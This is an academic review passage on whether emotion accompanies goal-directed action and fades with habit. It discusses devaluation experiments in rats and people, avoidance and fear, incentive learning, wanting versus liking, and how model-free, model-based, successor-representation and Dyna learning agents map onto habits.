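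Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, designed a game to help tell habits from goal-directed actions. Players saw vans and scooters that carried different ice creams. They pressed a key to collect ice creams that earned points and held back from those that lost them points. In the test, some ice creams kept their value, some lost it and some gained it. A player should hold back both from an ice cream that has lost its value and from one that never had any, but has learned to press the key only for the first, and that old response could get in the way. A player who is simply bad at holding back would make mistakes with both.

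Players did worse when the value had changed, whether it had gone up or down. In two experiments, the first with 28 people, longer training made the responses feel more automatic but didn't make players less flexible. The errors could come from habit, but they could also come from players sometimes forgetting the new values and acting on the old ones. The case for habit would have been stronger if longer training had made players less flexible.

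Time pressure seems to reveal habits better. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes an experiment in which overtrained people tended to give their more practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. The effect largely vanished at around three seconds. This suggests that people form habits in the laboratory but can usually override them if they have time to think. If so, a person who passes an ordinary devaluation test may still have a strong habit.

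Contingency degradation hasn't done better at detecting habits in humans. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports no sign of habit after three days of training. However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports an effect of training duration, and attributes many earlier failures to unfamiliar laboratory settings and practice crammed into a short time. The human evidence is mixed, and the clear shift from goal-directed action to habit seen in rats remains hard to reproduce.

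### Why else might a subject keep responding?

An animal that keeps pressing for a devalued outcome fails to show goal-directed control, but habit is only one possible reason.

**The subject may not know which action earns which outcome.** Someone who never learned that the left key brings popcorn has no reason to stop pressing it after eating too much popcorn. This can easily happen when every outcome is equally valuable during training, because people can get a perfect score by learning which key to press without learning what it earns. Researchers can ask human participants about the connections, and in de Wit and colleagues' avoidance experiments, everyone answered correctly. They can't ask a rat, but if a surprise or a new box makes an overtrained rat sensitive to devaluation again, it must have already known the connection.

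The devaluation may have failed in the earlier studies. People who have eaten their fill of M&Ms may still want to win some to take home, or they may press because they are bored. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this explains many of the apparent habits in those studies. They replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the two would now lose them money. Overtraining again had no detectable effect on sensitivity to devaluation among the 107 people they analysed. This time about two thirds fell into the group that clearly adjusted, including 40 of the 52 people with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one. If a single day had made most people habitual, as Pool and colleagues proposed, most people should have been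 habitual in the money version too.

In the same study, people who still rated the devalued picture as fairly pleasant tended to change their behaviour less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera and found a similar link between how much each person's liking for the food had dropped and how much their behaviour changed. The correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.3, and the researchers hadn't planned these analyses, so failed devaluation may account for only part of the insensitivity. Mistaking failed devaluation for habit is still a serious error for the question about emotion. A person who keeps pressing because they want the M&Ms is acting for a goal, but the test would wrongly class them as acting from habit, where Rolls expects little emotion.

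The remedy is to check that each individual no longer wants the outcome. An experimenter can offer the food to a rat and see if it eats, or ask a person how much they want it. A drop in the group's average isn't enough, because a large drop in a few people can lower the average even if others want the outcome as much as before.

**The subject may be confused, inattentive or exploring.** A rat that notices the pellets have stopped may try things out, and a person may miss an instruction. Keeping a second outcome valuable helps, because a subject who stops responding for the devalued outcome but continues for the valuable one has evidently followed the change. Equal responding for both is harder to interpret, so the ice cream game also included outcomes that had never been worth collecting. Inattention during the test is a fault in the experiment. It differs from the reduced attention to one's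 own behaviour that Bouton thinks helps to create habits, which may be part of what a habit is.

**The experiment may be too small to detect a difference.** Researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between the devalued and valued conditions, but small samples often miss a real difference by chance. Watson and colleagues note in their review that the length of the test can also affect the conclusion. The difference is usually largest at the start of extinction, so averaging over a long session can hide it. A stronger design includes a group with less training, checks that this group responds to devaluation, and tests whether the effect of devaluation differs between the two groups.

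Even with all these checks, a subject may keep responding because its goal-directed control is weak rather than because its habit is unusually strong. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do worse than others on devaluation tests, and de Wit and colleagues think impaired goal-directed control explains this better than strong habits do. In one earlier study, the patients' errors were related to their knowledge of which response earned which outcome, but not to their knowledge of which response went with which stimulus.

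Experimenters can separate habits from goal-directed control in rats by interfering with the brain. Damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum makes rats insensitive to devaluation even when they would normally be goal-directed. Damage to the outer part makes overtrained rats sensitive again, which suggests that a separate habit process had been driving their behaviour.

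## Does emotion accompany goal-directed action and fade with habit?

If emotion fades as an action becomes a habit, a well-practised animal should show less of the emotion that first accompanied the action. Rolls gives habitual avoidance as an example but cites no experiment for it. Psychologists have studied fear in well-practised avoidance since the 1950s. They found that fear declines, though probably not because the response has become a habit.

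### Fear during long avoidance training

Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. When the light in a dog's compartment went out, the dog had ten seconds to jump the barrier before a severe shock came through the floor. At first the dogs yelped, trembled and urinated. Most soon learned to jump in time, and with more practice they seemed calm and jumped almost as soon as the light went out. When the experimenters turned off the shock permanently, many dogs kept jumping for 200 trials or more.

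Solomon and Lyman Wynne proposed in 1954 that a practised dog jumps before its fear has time to develop. This is close to Rolls's idea of a response that needs no emotional state. Solomon and Wynne also noticed that when a dog happened to jump late, it often became upset and then jumped quickly again on the next few trials. But they judged the dogs' fear mostly by watching them.

Leon Kamin, C. J. Brimer and Abraham Black measured fear more directly in 1963. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, and then taught them in a different box to avoid a shock by moving when a warning signal came on. Some rats stopped training after a single successful avoidance, and others after 3, 9 or 27 in a row. Back at the lever, the experimenters turned on the signal while the rats were pressing for food. A frightened rat stops pressing, so researchers usually score fear in this test as a ratio:

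suppression ratio = presses during the signal ÷ (presses during the signal + presses in an equal period just before it)

A rat that ignores the signal scores 0.5, and a rat that stops pressing completely scores 0. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row still feared the signal somewhat, but less than rats that had avoided the shock 9 times in a row. At first sight, this is the decline that Rolls describes, although he doesn't cite the experiment.

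The rats with the longest training had also heard the signal many times without a shock, which could have reduced their fear by itself. Mark Starr and Susan Mineka tested this explanation in 1977 by pairing each rat with a partner that received the same signals and shocks but couldn't control them. As before, the rats that could avoid the shock became less afraid after long training. Their partners didn't, so hearing the signal repeatedly without a shock wasn't enough to explain the change.

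In a second experiment, some of the partners also received a separate stimulus each time the first rat avoided the shock. These partners lost their fear too. Starr and Mineka concluded that fear declines because the response gives the animal feedback that the danger has passed. The partners had no response that could become a habit, so habit can't explain why they became less afraid.

This doesn't prove that fear and habit are unrelated. Twenty-seven avoidances are few compared with the hundreds of rewarded presses in a typical habit experiment, and neither study devalued the shock to test whether the rats were avoiding it by habit. Avoidance can be goal-directed even when it is well learned. In 2014 Anushka Fernando and colleagues trained rats to press a lever to avoid shocks, then gave them shocks together with morphine, away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever without the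 drug, they pressed less than rats that had received the morphine and the shocks separately. Their pressing depended on how bad they had found the shock, as it should if they were pressing to avoid it.

### When avoidance is no longer possible

The feedback explanation predicts that fear will return if the animal can't make its usual response. Solomon and colleagues sometimes put a glass barrier between the two compartments, and dogs that had been calm became agitated again when they couldn't jump.

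Peter Lovibond and colleagues reported a similar effect in people in 2008. Volunteers learned to press a button after a warning signal to cancel a shock. As they learned, their expectation of a shock and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, fell. Both rose again when the button was no longer available.

Rolls can accept these results, which resemble his 1990 example of an animal whose usual jump is blocked. The return of fear shows that the animal still knows the signal is dangerous, but not that it was afraid while its response was working.

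The human results are harder to reconcile with the other half of Rolls's claim, that emotion accompanies goal-directed action. The volunteers probably pressed the button because they knew it cancelled the shock, and they became calmer because they expected it to work. Someone who puts on a seat belt to avoid injury is also acting for a goal, usually without fear. Practice makes an action more automatic, but it also makes the outcome more predictable and the person more confident of controlling it. Greater predictability or confidence could reduce emotion even if the action never became a habit.

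To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who avoid a shock equally well but differ in whether they pass a devaluation test. Claire Gillan and colleagues came close in 2014. They trained 25 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 25 people without it to avoid shocks, then disconnected the electrodes so that one of the shocks could no longer happen. After a short period of training, both groups could hold back the unnecessary response. After long training, the patients made the unnecessary response more often than the others. The groups didn't differ in arousal at any stage, or in how much they expected a shock after the test. The group with stronger habits was therefore no calmer, although a simple version of Rolls's claim predicts it would be. But the study was small, and a difference between groups doesn't show how one person's arousal changes as a habit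 forms.

Compulsions outside the laboratory are an even clearer case of repetitive behaviour with strong emotion. Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder become anxious after touching something they think is contaminated, and feel better after washing. If their washing is a habit, habits can occur with intense emotion. But if they wash to reduce their anxiety, the washing is goal-directed, and the anxiety is what Rolls would expect. Psychiatrists disagree about how much of a compulsion is habit, so compulsions can't settle the question, though they do show that repeating an action thousands of times doesn't necessarily make it unemotional.

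### Emotion during everyday habits

In two diary studies of ordinary behaviour from 2002, Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy had people write down once an hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same circumstances.

People's thoughts often wandered to something unrelated during habits, while during other behaviour they tended to think about what they were doing. They also felt less stressed during habits. This is probably the most direct everyday evidence for Rolls's claim, because it comes from people's reports of their feelings and not from bodily responses, which Rolls distrusts.

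However, the studies show only a correlation. Brushing one's teeth is less stressful than taking an exam, and would be even if both were goal-directed. People may also form habits mostly in calm, predictable situations, so the situation could explain both the habit and the lack of stress. Stress is also only one emotion, and a person who feels no stress on their usual walk to work may still enjoy it.

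Wood and colleagues also identified habits by how often and where people did things, without testing whether people would stop if the outcome lost its value. Someone who makes coffee every morning may do so because they want coffee, and would stop if their doctor told them to. The studies are good evidence that familiar behaviour is less stressful, but weaker evidence that emotion depends on the difference between habit and goal-directed action.

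### Why a rat may need to taste the food again

Research on incentive learning supports the positive half of Rolls's claim, that goal-directed action involves emotion. Incentive learning is learning what an outcome is worth in a new bodily state by experiencing it in that state. Rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry may not press less when they become less hungry, unless they have already eaten that food in the less hungry state. Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that rats trained when they weren't hungry likewise didn't press more when they became hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

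A similar effect occurs after illness. In 1991 Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to work for a sugary solution and then made them ill once. In a later extinction test, the rats kept working for the solution unless they had tasted it again since the illness. A rat in the box with two levers may still know that L leads to sucrose, and illness may already have changed how it will react to the taste. But until the rat tastes the sucrose again, the reward in its model-based calculation stays at 1, so it will keep pressing L. An experimenter could mistake this goal-directed press for a habit.

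Balleine and Dickinson compared this with Dickinson's experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon and was later ill after drinking too much wine. The illness changed his reaction to the taste of watermelon without changing his plans, so he went looking for more and discovered that he no longer liked it only when he tasted it.

They concluded that affect, meaning a pleasant or unpleasant reaction to an outcome, connects the body's needs to the system that plans actions. On their account, the planning system has no direct access to the body's state, so it learns an outcome's value from how the animal reacts when it experiences that outcome. In his work with Balleine, Dickinson went further and suggested that animals may need conscious feelings for this purpose.

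Balleine and Dickinson's best evidence for the role of affect used ondansetron, a drug that prevents nausea. In 1995 they and a colleague paired two foods with illness in rats. The rats then tasted one food again under ondansetron and the other without it. When they could later work for either food, without the drug, they worked more for the one they had tasted under ondansetron. The rats lowered a food's value mainly when they could feel sick on tasting it, or at least when the brain processes that cause nausea could work normally.

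That last qualification matters because the drug blocks a biological process, and the experiment can't show whether the rat also has a feeling. A program could behave the same way by storing a number for each outcome and changing it only when it encounters the outcome again. A critic can therefore accept the result and deny that it is evidence about feelings. This is less of a problem for Rolls, who doesn't require an emotional state to be conscious.

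Other critics doubt that the second taste is always necessary. Robert Rescorla reported in 1994 that rats could reduce their responding after a single illness without tasting the food again. Similarly, in the salt experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, rats deprived of salt pressed harder without tasting it in their new state. Dickinson answered that this effect was largely Pavlovian, because the rats had learned to associate their surroundings with salt and their need for salt made those surroundings more exciting. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found support for such a direct effect in 2013. Their rats had learned to turn away from a lever whose appearance predicted a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The first time the researchers made the rats crave salt, the rats approached and nibbled the lever before tasting salt in that state. A new bodily need can therefore change an animal's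 response to a cue immediately, even if its goal-directed actions sometimes need a new taste.

Incentive learning also complicates Rolls's requirement that a motivated animal stop working for a devalued goal at once. His usual example is feeding an animal one food until it is full. The animal stops working for that food partly because it eats the food as it becomes full, and so learns what the food is now worth. If its hunger were reduced in some other way, it might keep working for the food even though its behaviour was goal-directed.

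The rat feels sick, or not, when it tastes the food. When it later decides whether to press, it can use the value it has already learned without tasting the food again. The experiments therefore show that affect helps set the goals of goal-directed action, but not that the rat is in an emotional state while it presses. They fit Rolls's newer terminology quite well, because it places emotion after the outcome. But a rat that presses by habit also tastes what it earns, so the affect that sets goals is not unique to goal-directed animals.

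### Killcross on rats and primates

Much of the research on habit, including the work by Dickinson that Rolls cites, used rats, while Rolls's evidence about emotion comes mainly from monkeys and people. Simon Killcross criticised Rolls's almost complete reliance on primates in *Reinforcement and punishment* (2000), a commentary on Rolls's book *The Brain and Emotion*. He argued that it may have led Rolls to overlook evidence from other experiments about how the systems for reward and punishment are related, and about what makes behaviour instrumental. His subtitle suggests that separate systems may handle action and emotion.

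Earlier work by Killcross, Trevor Robbins and Barry Everitt gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In 1997 they gave rats two levers that both produced food, one of which also turned on a signal that sometimes came before a shock. Normal rats learned to avoid that lever, and they briefly stopped pressing whenever the signal came on. Damage to one part of the amygdala impaired the choice of lever but not the pause, while damage to another part impaired the pause but not the choice. A rat can therefore lose one response to danger and keep the other, so it is hard to say which response shows whether the rat is afraid.

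Rolls's later work contains a partial answer. He ties emotion to goal-directed action, not to freezing, so the rat that still chooses the safe lever would have the more relevant ability. He also reports that different neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex respond to punishers and to missing rewards, so his theory doesn't need a single system for all bad outcomes. He says he concentrates on primates because the rodent brain organises reward very differently.

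But this last reply creates a problem for Rolls's claim about habit. If rat brains are a poor guide to human emotion, experiments on rats can't easily show how human emotion changes when an action becomes a habit. He would need to show that the same people or monkeys become less emotional as their behaviour stops depending on the value of its goal.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory gives a different explanation of why an animal might keep working for an outcome it no longer enjoys. They use "wanting" for the pull of a reward, or of a cue that predicts it, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. This wanting need not be conscious. They measure liking in rats by facial reactions. A rat sticks out its tongue rhythmically when it tastes something sweet and gapes at something bitter. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain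 stopped eating voluntarily, but still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes.

Rolls doubts that these reactions measure what a food is worth to the animal. Rats still make them when only the brainstem controls behaviour, so they may be reflexes. In people, he argues, wanting and liking normally change together. People who have eaten their fill of one food rate it as no longer pleasant and stop eating it, but they find a different food pleasant and will eat more. Rolls concludes that we normally want things because we like them, so he suspects habit when a rat keeps responding for a devalued outcome.

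People can keep doing something they get no pleasure from. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. Among people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema, those given stale popcorn ate about as much as those given fresh, although they said they didn't like it. Similar people watching music videos in a meeting room ate less of the stale popcorn. This looks like habit, as Rolls would say. But the people in the cinema still had an unpleasant reaction while eating out of habit, even though it had little effect on how much they ate. The study therefore supports the claim that habits don't need emotion more than the claim that emotion disappears with habit.

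Rolls's reply works less well against the experiments that Berridge and Robinson rely on most. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar, and separately taught them that a cue predicted sugar. They then tested the rats without sugar, after injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that dopamine strongly affects. The cue made the rats press more, and amphetamine increased this effect without making them like sugar more. Amphetamine made little difference when the cue was absent. A habit triggered by the lever should appear whenever the lever is present, so habit doesn't easily explain why the extra pressing depended on the cue.

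In 2018 Bryan Singer, Terry Robinson and colleagues made rats solve a new puzzle each day to get cocaine, so that no fixed response could become a habit. The rats still developed signs of addiction, such as working harder for the drug. They met Rolls's criterion for motivated behaviour because they were finding new ways to reach a goal.

In his 2025 review, Rolls accepts some of this evidence. He agrees that drugs that block dopamine can reduce how much people want food or cocaine without reducing how much they like it, and that repeated drug use may increase wanting. But he attributes these cases to drugs interfering with a system that normally keeps wanting and liking together. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often the two separate in a healthy brain.

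Even if motivation only occasionally separates from the value of an outcome, it can confound the devaluation test. Peter Holland found in 2004 that a cue associated with food could still make rats press a lever more after he had devalued the food. An animal may therefore fail the test because a cue motivates it to act, rather than because it has a habit. It could then be strongly motivated at a moment when the habit explanation doesn't require it to be. An experimenter could try to tell the two apart by removing the practised lever and offering a new way to get the food. A rat with only a habit would have no reason to learn the new action, but a rat that still wanted the food might learn it.

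## Is model-free learning habit, and is model-based learning goal-directed?

Rolls's claim about habit applies to artificial agents only if model-free learning is habit and model-based learning is goal-directed. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) made the standard argument for this pairing in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*.

Later research supports the link between model-based learning and goal-directed action better than the link between model-free learning and habit. Researchers have also designed agents that fit neither pair.

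### The two levers after devaluation

Daw and colleagues use "caching" to mean storing values and "tree search" to mean working them out from a model. A cached value isn't linked to any particular outcome, so it stays the same if an outcome becomes worthless.

The box with two levers shows the difference. Two agents, one model-free and one model-based, have learned to press L, which gives sucrose worth 1, rather than R, which gives a pellet worth 0.5. The experimenter now lowers the reward for sucrose to 0 and puts each agent directly into chamber A, so that it can learn the new reward without pressing a lever. The experimenter then switches learning off and returns the agents to the levers.

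| Agent | Value of L | Value of R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 (stored) | 0.5 (stored) | L |
| Model-based | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | R |

The model-free agent presses L, as an overtrained rat would. It has had the same experience of worthless sucrose as the model-based agent, but that experience does not change its stored value for L. Switching learning off, like testing a rat in extinction, prevents the agent from learning L's new value by pressing it and receiving the sucrose.

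If learning stays on, the model-free agent does change. Suppose it updates its values at the end of each episode with a learning rate of 0.1. Every press of L now earns 0, so the update is:

Q(L) ← Q(L) + 0.1 × [0 − Q(L)] = 0.9 × Q(L)

Each press therefore removes a tenth of the remaining value. After six presses Q(L) is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, still above the 0.5 stored for R. After seven it is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and the agent switches to R. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would switch after 69 presses.

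The switch can take longer if the agent updates after every step. Suppose it also stores a value for being in chamber A, and the experimenter devalued the sucrose somewhere else, so that this value is still 1. The first press of L then doesn't change Q(L), because it takes the agent to a chamber whose value hasn't changed. Only the value of the chamber falls, when the agent gets the sucrose. Q(L) falls gradually over later visits, and without discounting the agent needs 17 presses before Q(R) is higher than Q(L).

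### Which system takes control?

Tree search copes much better with change, but Daw and colleagues explain why an animal would still store values: both methods make errors, for different reasons. Caching learns slowly because information about an outcome has to spread back to the actions that led to it. Tree search can use each new experience immediately, but an animal has to take shortcuts when the tree is large. Daw and colleagues modeled the errors from these shortcuts as noise that builds up with each step of the search.

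In their model, each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and the animal uses the estimate from the more certain system. Suppose tree search gives L a value of 0 with a variance of 0.02, and caching gives it a value of 1 with a variance of 0.01. The animal uses the cached value and probably presses L, even though the tree-search estimate reflects that the sucrose is worthless. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds. If a lever is known to deliver a reward half the time, its value is certain, although the outcome of each press is not.

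Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that has to press a lever and then go to a food tray to get a pellet. Early in training, tree search gave more certain estimates than caching because it made better use of the few trials available. With more training, caching gave the more certain estimates for the lever press, so the simulated rat's lever pressing stopped responding to devaluation. Going to the tray stayed goal-directed because it is only one step from the food and needs less searching. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, even the first action in the sequence stayed goal-directed, because the rat had less experience of each action.

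Real rats also stay goal-directed when they learn two actions for two foods, and weaker evidence suggests they do the same when going to the food tray. However, Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern, not exact response rates. Their simulated rat also works in separate trials, so the simulations don't explain why rats form habits faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. They also predict that long training leads to habit, an effect that researchers have struggled to reproduce in people.

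The result for the lever press depends on the noise in tree search. Without that noise, tree search would keep its early advantage, and the simulated rat would have no reason to rely on stored values. Under this rule, an artificial agent that can search a small problem exactly, such as the box with two levers, would therefore not need to form a habit. The rule explains why an animal with limited time and memory might form one.

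Kool and colleagues argue that people also weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In one experiment, people relied more on model-based choice when the reward at stake was five times as large, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more. Multiplying the rewards doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate, so a rule based only on certainty doesn't explain this.

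Daw and colleagues offer another explanation for incentive learning. Balleine and Dickinson thought that a rat made ill by a sugary solution keeps working for it because its planning system hasn't yet learned the new value. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the solution again makes the planning system more certain, which lets it take control from the caching system. They predict that rats whose caching system has been damaged wouldn't need the second taste. On Balleine and Dickinson's account, a rat that keeps pressing before it tastes the solution again is pursuing a goal that it wrongly thinks is still good, whereas on Daw and colleagues' account it is acting from habit.

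Daw and colleagues mention emotion only in passing, citing an idea from economics that impulsive or emotional influences interfere with a more rational system. They identify those influences with the caching system, which they think also produces habits. Rolls instead associates emotion with goal-directed action. Daw and colleagues also reject the idea that only one of the systems is rational, since both pursue the same rewards in their model. The match between habit and model-free learning therefore doesn't by itself show which system has more to do with emotion.

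### Do people who plan more also pass the devaluation test?

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested whether the two divisions match in people. They note that the case for a match had been largely theoretical until then. In their first experiment, 90 participants recruited online repeatedly chose between two images. Each image led to its own second image on 70% of trials and to the other's on 30%. The second image sometimes paid a coin worth 25 cents, and its chance of paying changed slowly during the game.

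The unusual trials show how a person is choosing. Suppose someone picks the left image, gets the second image that usually follows the right one, and wins a coin. A model-free learner tends to pick the left image again because that choice led to a reward, while a model-based learner tends to switch to the right image because it is more likely to lead back to that second image. The researchers used these patterns to give each person a model-free score and a model-based score.

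Participants played one game for gold coins and another for silver coins. After 200 trials, they learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. The researchers then tested them with the results of each choice hidden, as in an extinction test. Every choice cost 1 cent, so a goal-directed person should have stopped playing for the worthless coins. The researchers measured sensitivity to devaluation by subtracting the number of responses for worthless coins from the number for valuable ones. A score of 10 meant a person always responded for the valuable coins and never for the worthless ones, and a score of 0 meant they responded equally often for both.

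The average score on the devaluation test was about 3.4, with peaks at 0 and 10. People whose model-based score was one standard deviation above average scored about 1.26 points higher on the test (standard error 0.43). For the model-free score, the difference was 0.18 points (standard error 0.43), so there was no sign that model-free learning predicted habit.

A possible flaw in this experiment was that the colour of the screen's border told participants which coin was at stake, so they could have stopped playing without using anything they had learned about the images. In a second experiment, with 95 new participants, each second image paid a different kind of coin, and people chose between the two first images in the test. Just before the devaluation, the researchers made the coin that was about to become worthless much easier to win, so that most people preferred the image that led to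 it. Model-based learning again predicted who would change their choice (p = 0.0002), and model-free learning did not (p = 0.70).

Gillan and colleagues also checked that people had understood the devaluation. In the first experiment, people given four seconds to grab coins took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. People who failed the comprehension quiz more times tended to do slightly worse on some measures, but this didn't explain the link between model-based learning and performance on the devaluation test.

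This is fairly good evidence that model-based learning and goal-directed action are related. But the researchers didn't change how much anyone planned, so some other difference between people could explain both. The finding about model-free learning is harder to interpret. Gillan and colleagues suggest that the model-free score may be a less sensitive measure, that habits may take over by default unless a person plans, or that model-free learning may have nothing to do with forming habits.

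### Habits without values

In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) defend a version of the last possibility. They point out that psychologists traditionally understood a habit as a response made without evaluating what it will bring. Most model-free agents do evaluate their actions. A Q-learning agent, for example, compares the values of L and R each time it chooses.

In Miller and colleagues' model, habits come from repetition. Each time an agent takes an action in a certain situation, the habit of taking it there becomes stronger, and the habits of taking other actions there become weaker. If H is the strength of a habit and α is how fast it changes, the rule for the action that the agent has just taken is:

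H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

For the other actions, a 0 replaces the 1. The rule has no reward term. If α is 0.1 and the habit of pressing L starts at 0, then 20 presses in a row raise it to 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. If the sucrose then becomes worthless and the agent presses L again, the habit still rises, to about 0.89. The same press would lower a model-free agent's stored value for L by a tenth.

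An agent that only repeated its past actions would have no reason to start pressing the better lever. In Miller and colleagues' model, a separate goal-directed system first chooses L because it leads to sucrose, and the habit develops as the agent keeps choosing it. Repetition alone also can't determine when the habit takes over, because rats on ratio schedules have good reason to press a lot but tend to stay goal-directed. The model therefore also needs a rule that keeps the goal-directed system in control when pressing clearly affects how much food arrives.

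Miller and colleagues report that their model reproduces the way overtrained animals fail to respond to outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, and the effect of reward schedules on how quickly habits form. It also explains why people and animals in repeated-choice tasks often repeat their last choice more than its rewards justify. These results show that habits could work without stored values, but not that brains form them this way. There is also evidence for the model-free account, since the activity of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction errors that model-free agents learn from.

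Psychologists who study everyday behaviour often hold a similar view. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes habits as associations in memory between a context and a response, and argues that they don't depend on goals. It also describes the opposing view that habitual behaviour does depend on goals.

If Miller and colleagues are right, a Q-learning agent is not a habit system. It fails the devaluation test, but so does any agent that doesn't connect its actions with their current outcomes. Its choices depend on how much reward it expects, whereas habits as Miller and colleagues define them do not. It also differs from a goal-directed animal because it has no record of what the reward will be. Model-free agents that adjust their policy directly, without storing values, come closer to habit, although reward still determines which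 actions become more likely.

This matters for applying Rolls's account because he doesn't clearly choose between the two descriptions. The dopamine error signal that he thinks trains habits seems model-free. But his idea that habits need no intervening state fits habits without values better than it fits Q-learning, which represents value but not the goal that the value belongs to.

### An agent that stores predictions instead of values

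The successor representation is a stored prediction of which states will follow from the present one. An agent combines this prediction with current rewards to work out the value of an action:

value of an action = Σ (expected future visits to a state after the action) × (current reward of that state)

The sum runs over all the states the agent might reach, and visits further in the future count for less. For the box, we can treat getting the sucrose and getting the pellet as separate states and leave out the discounting. The agent stores one row for each lever.

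| After pressing | Chamber A | Chamber B | Sucrose | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the reward for sucrose falls to 0, the agent calculates 1 × 0 = 0 for L and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for R, so it presses R at once and passes the devaluation test. *Reward Bases* (2024), a paper about learning from several types of reward, notes that an agent with such a table can recalculate its values immediately after any change in rewards.

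Now suppose the sucrose keeps its value of 1, but the experimenter swaps the foods, so that chamber A contains the pellet and chamber B the sucrose. The experimenter shows the agent the swap by placing it directly in each chamber, with no lever presses. A model-based agent combines its old knowledge that R leads to B with its new knowledge that B contains sucrose, and presses R. The agent with the successor representation has learned what each chamber now leads to, but its row for L still predicts sucrose, so it presses L and gets the pellet. To correct the row, it has to press the levers again.

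The stored predictions also assume that the agent will keep behaving as before. Suppose chamber A also contained a dish of salt solution, which the agent had always ignored in favour of the sucrose. If the sucrose became worthless and the salt solution rose in value to 0.8, a model-based agent would press L and drink the salt solution. The agent with the successor representation would still predict that pressing L leads to the sucrose, so it would press R for a pellet worth 0.5.

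An agent can learn these rows from prediction errors, much as Q-learning corrects its stored values. The error here is the difference between how often the agent expected to visit a state and how often it did, rather than between expected and received reward. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) argues that the brain could therefore make choices that look model-based using the kind of learning that researchers associate with model-free agents. So we can't tell from how an agent learns whether it will pass a devaluation test.

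Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for this mixture of success and failure in people. In tasks of this kind, as *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes them, people first learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, where either the rewards have swapped places or the third images have swapped places along with their rewards. Both changes make the sequence that used to be worse the better one. Finally, people choose between the first images, which they haven't seen since the change.

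A model-based agent should adapt equally well to a change in the rewards and a change in the order of the images, and a simple model-free agent should adapt to neither. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to the change in rewards, as the successor representation predicts. But people also adapted somewhat to the change in order, which an agent relying only on the successor representation wouldn't do, so they probably use a mixture of methods. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the finding points to "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit", in which a person acts on an outdated prediction about what will happen, although they know what that outcome would be worth.

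The result has another possible explanation, because a planner can also adapt poorly to a new order of events if it learns that order slowly. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) compares the successor representation with a model-based agent that learns about rewards with a learning rate of 0.9, but about which state follows which with a rate of only 0.3. In the box, one taste of worthless sucrose would lower its reward to 0.1 for such an agent, and the agent would switch to R. If the foods were swapped instead, the agent would still give chamber A a 70% chance of containing sucrose after one visit to each chamber. It would value L at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and R at 0.65, and press the wrong lever. A second visit to each chamber would correct the mistake.

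The successor representation is a difficult case for Rolls's purposes. When the agent chooses L, it predicts that sucrose will follow and has a current value for sucrose, which is close to representing the value of a goal. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) nonetheless calls such behaviour not fully goal-directed, because the agent has trouble when the route to the goal changes. An ordinary devaluation test would not detect this limitation, because it changes only the value of the outcome.

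### Learning from simulated experience

An agent can also use its model to train its stored values rather than to choose actions. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a design in which an agent learns from both real experience and experience it simulates with its model. In the box, such an agent could learn that sucrose is worthless and then, while resting, simulate pressing L seven times. With a learning rate of 0.1, its stored value for L would fall to 0.48, and it would press R the next time it had a real choice. It would make that choice just by looking up two stored numbers, as a model-free agent does.

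Kool and colleagues describe evidence from Gershman, Markman and Otto's 2014 experiment that people learn in this way. Volunteers first learned which image led to which coloured screen, and then that one image, for example the one leading to the green screen, earned more. Next, they made choices only on the coloured screens and found that the blue one paid better. When they chose between the images again, they tended to shift towards the one that led to blue. They had been told that only the choice of image would now earn money, so a model-based agent would have had no reason to switch.

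A distracting task weakened this shift when people did it while learning about the coloured screens, but not when they did it during the final choice. A short rest before the final choice made the shift stronger. These results suggest that people had changed their stored values before the final choice and were not planning as they chose.

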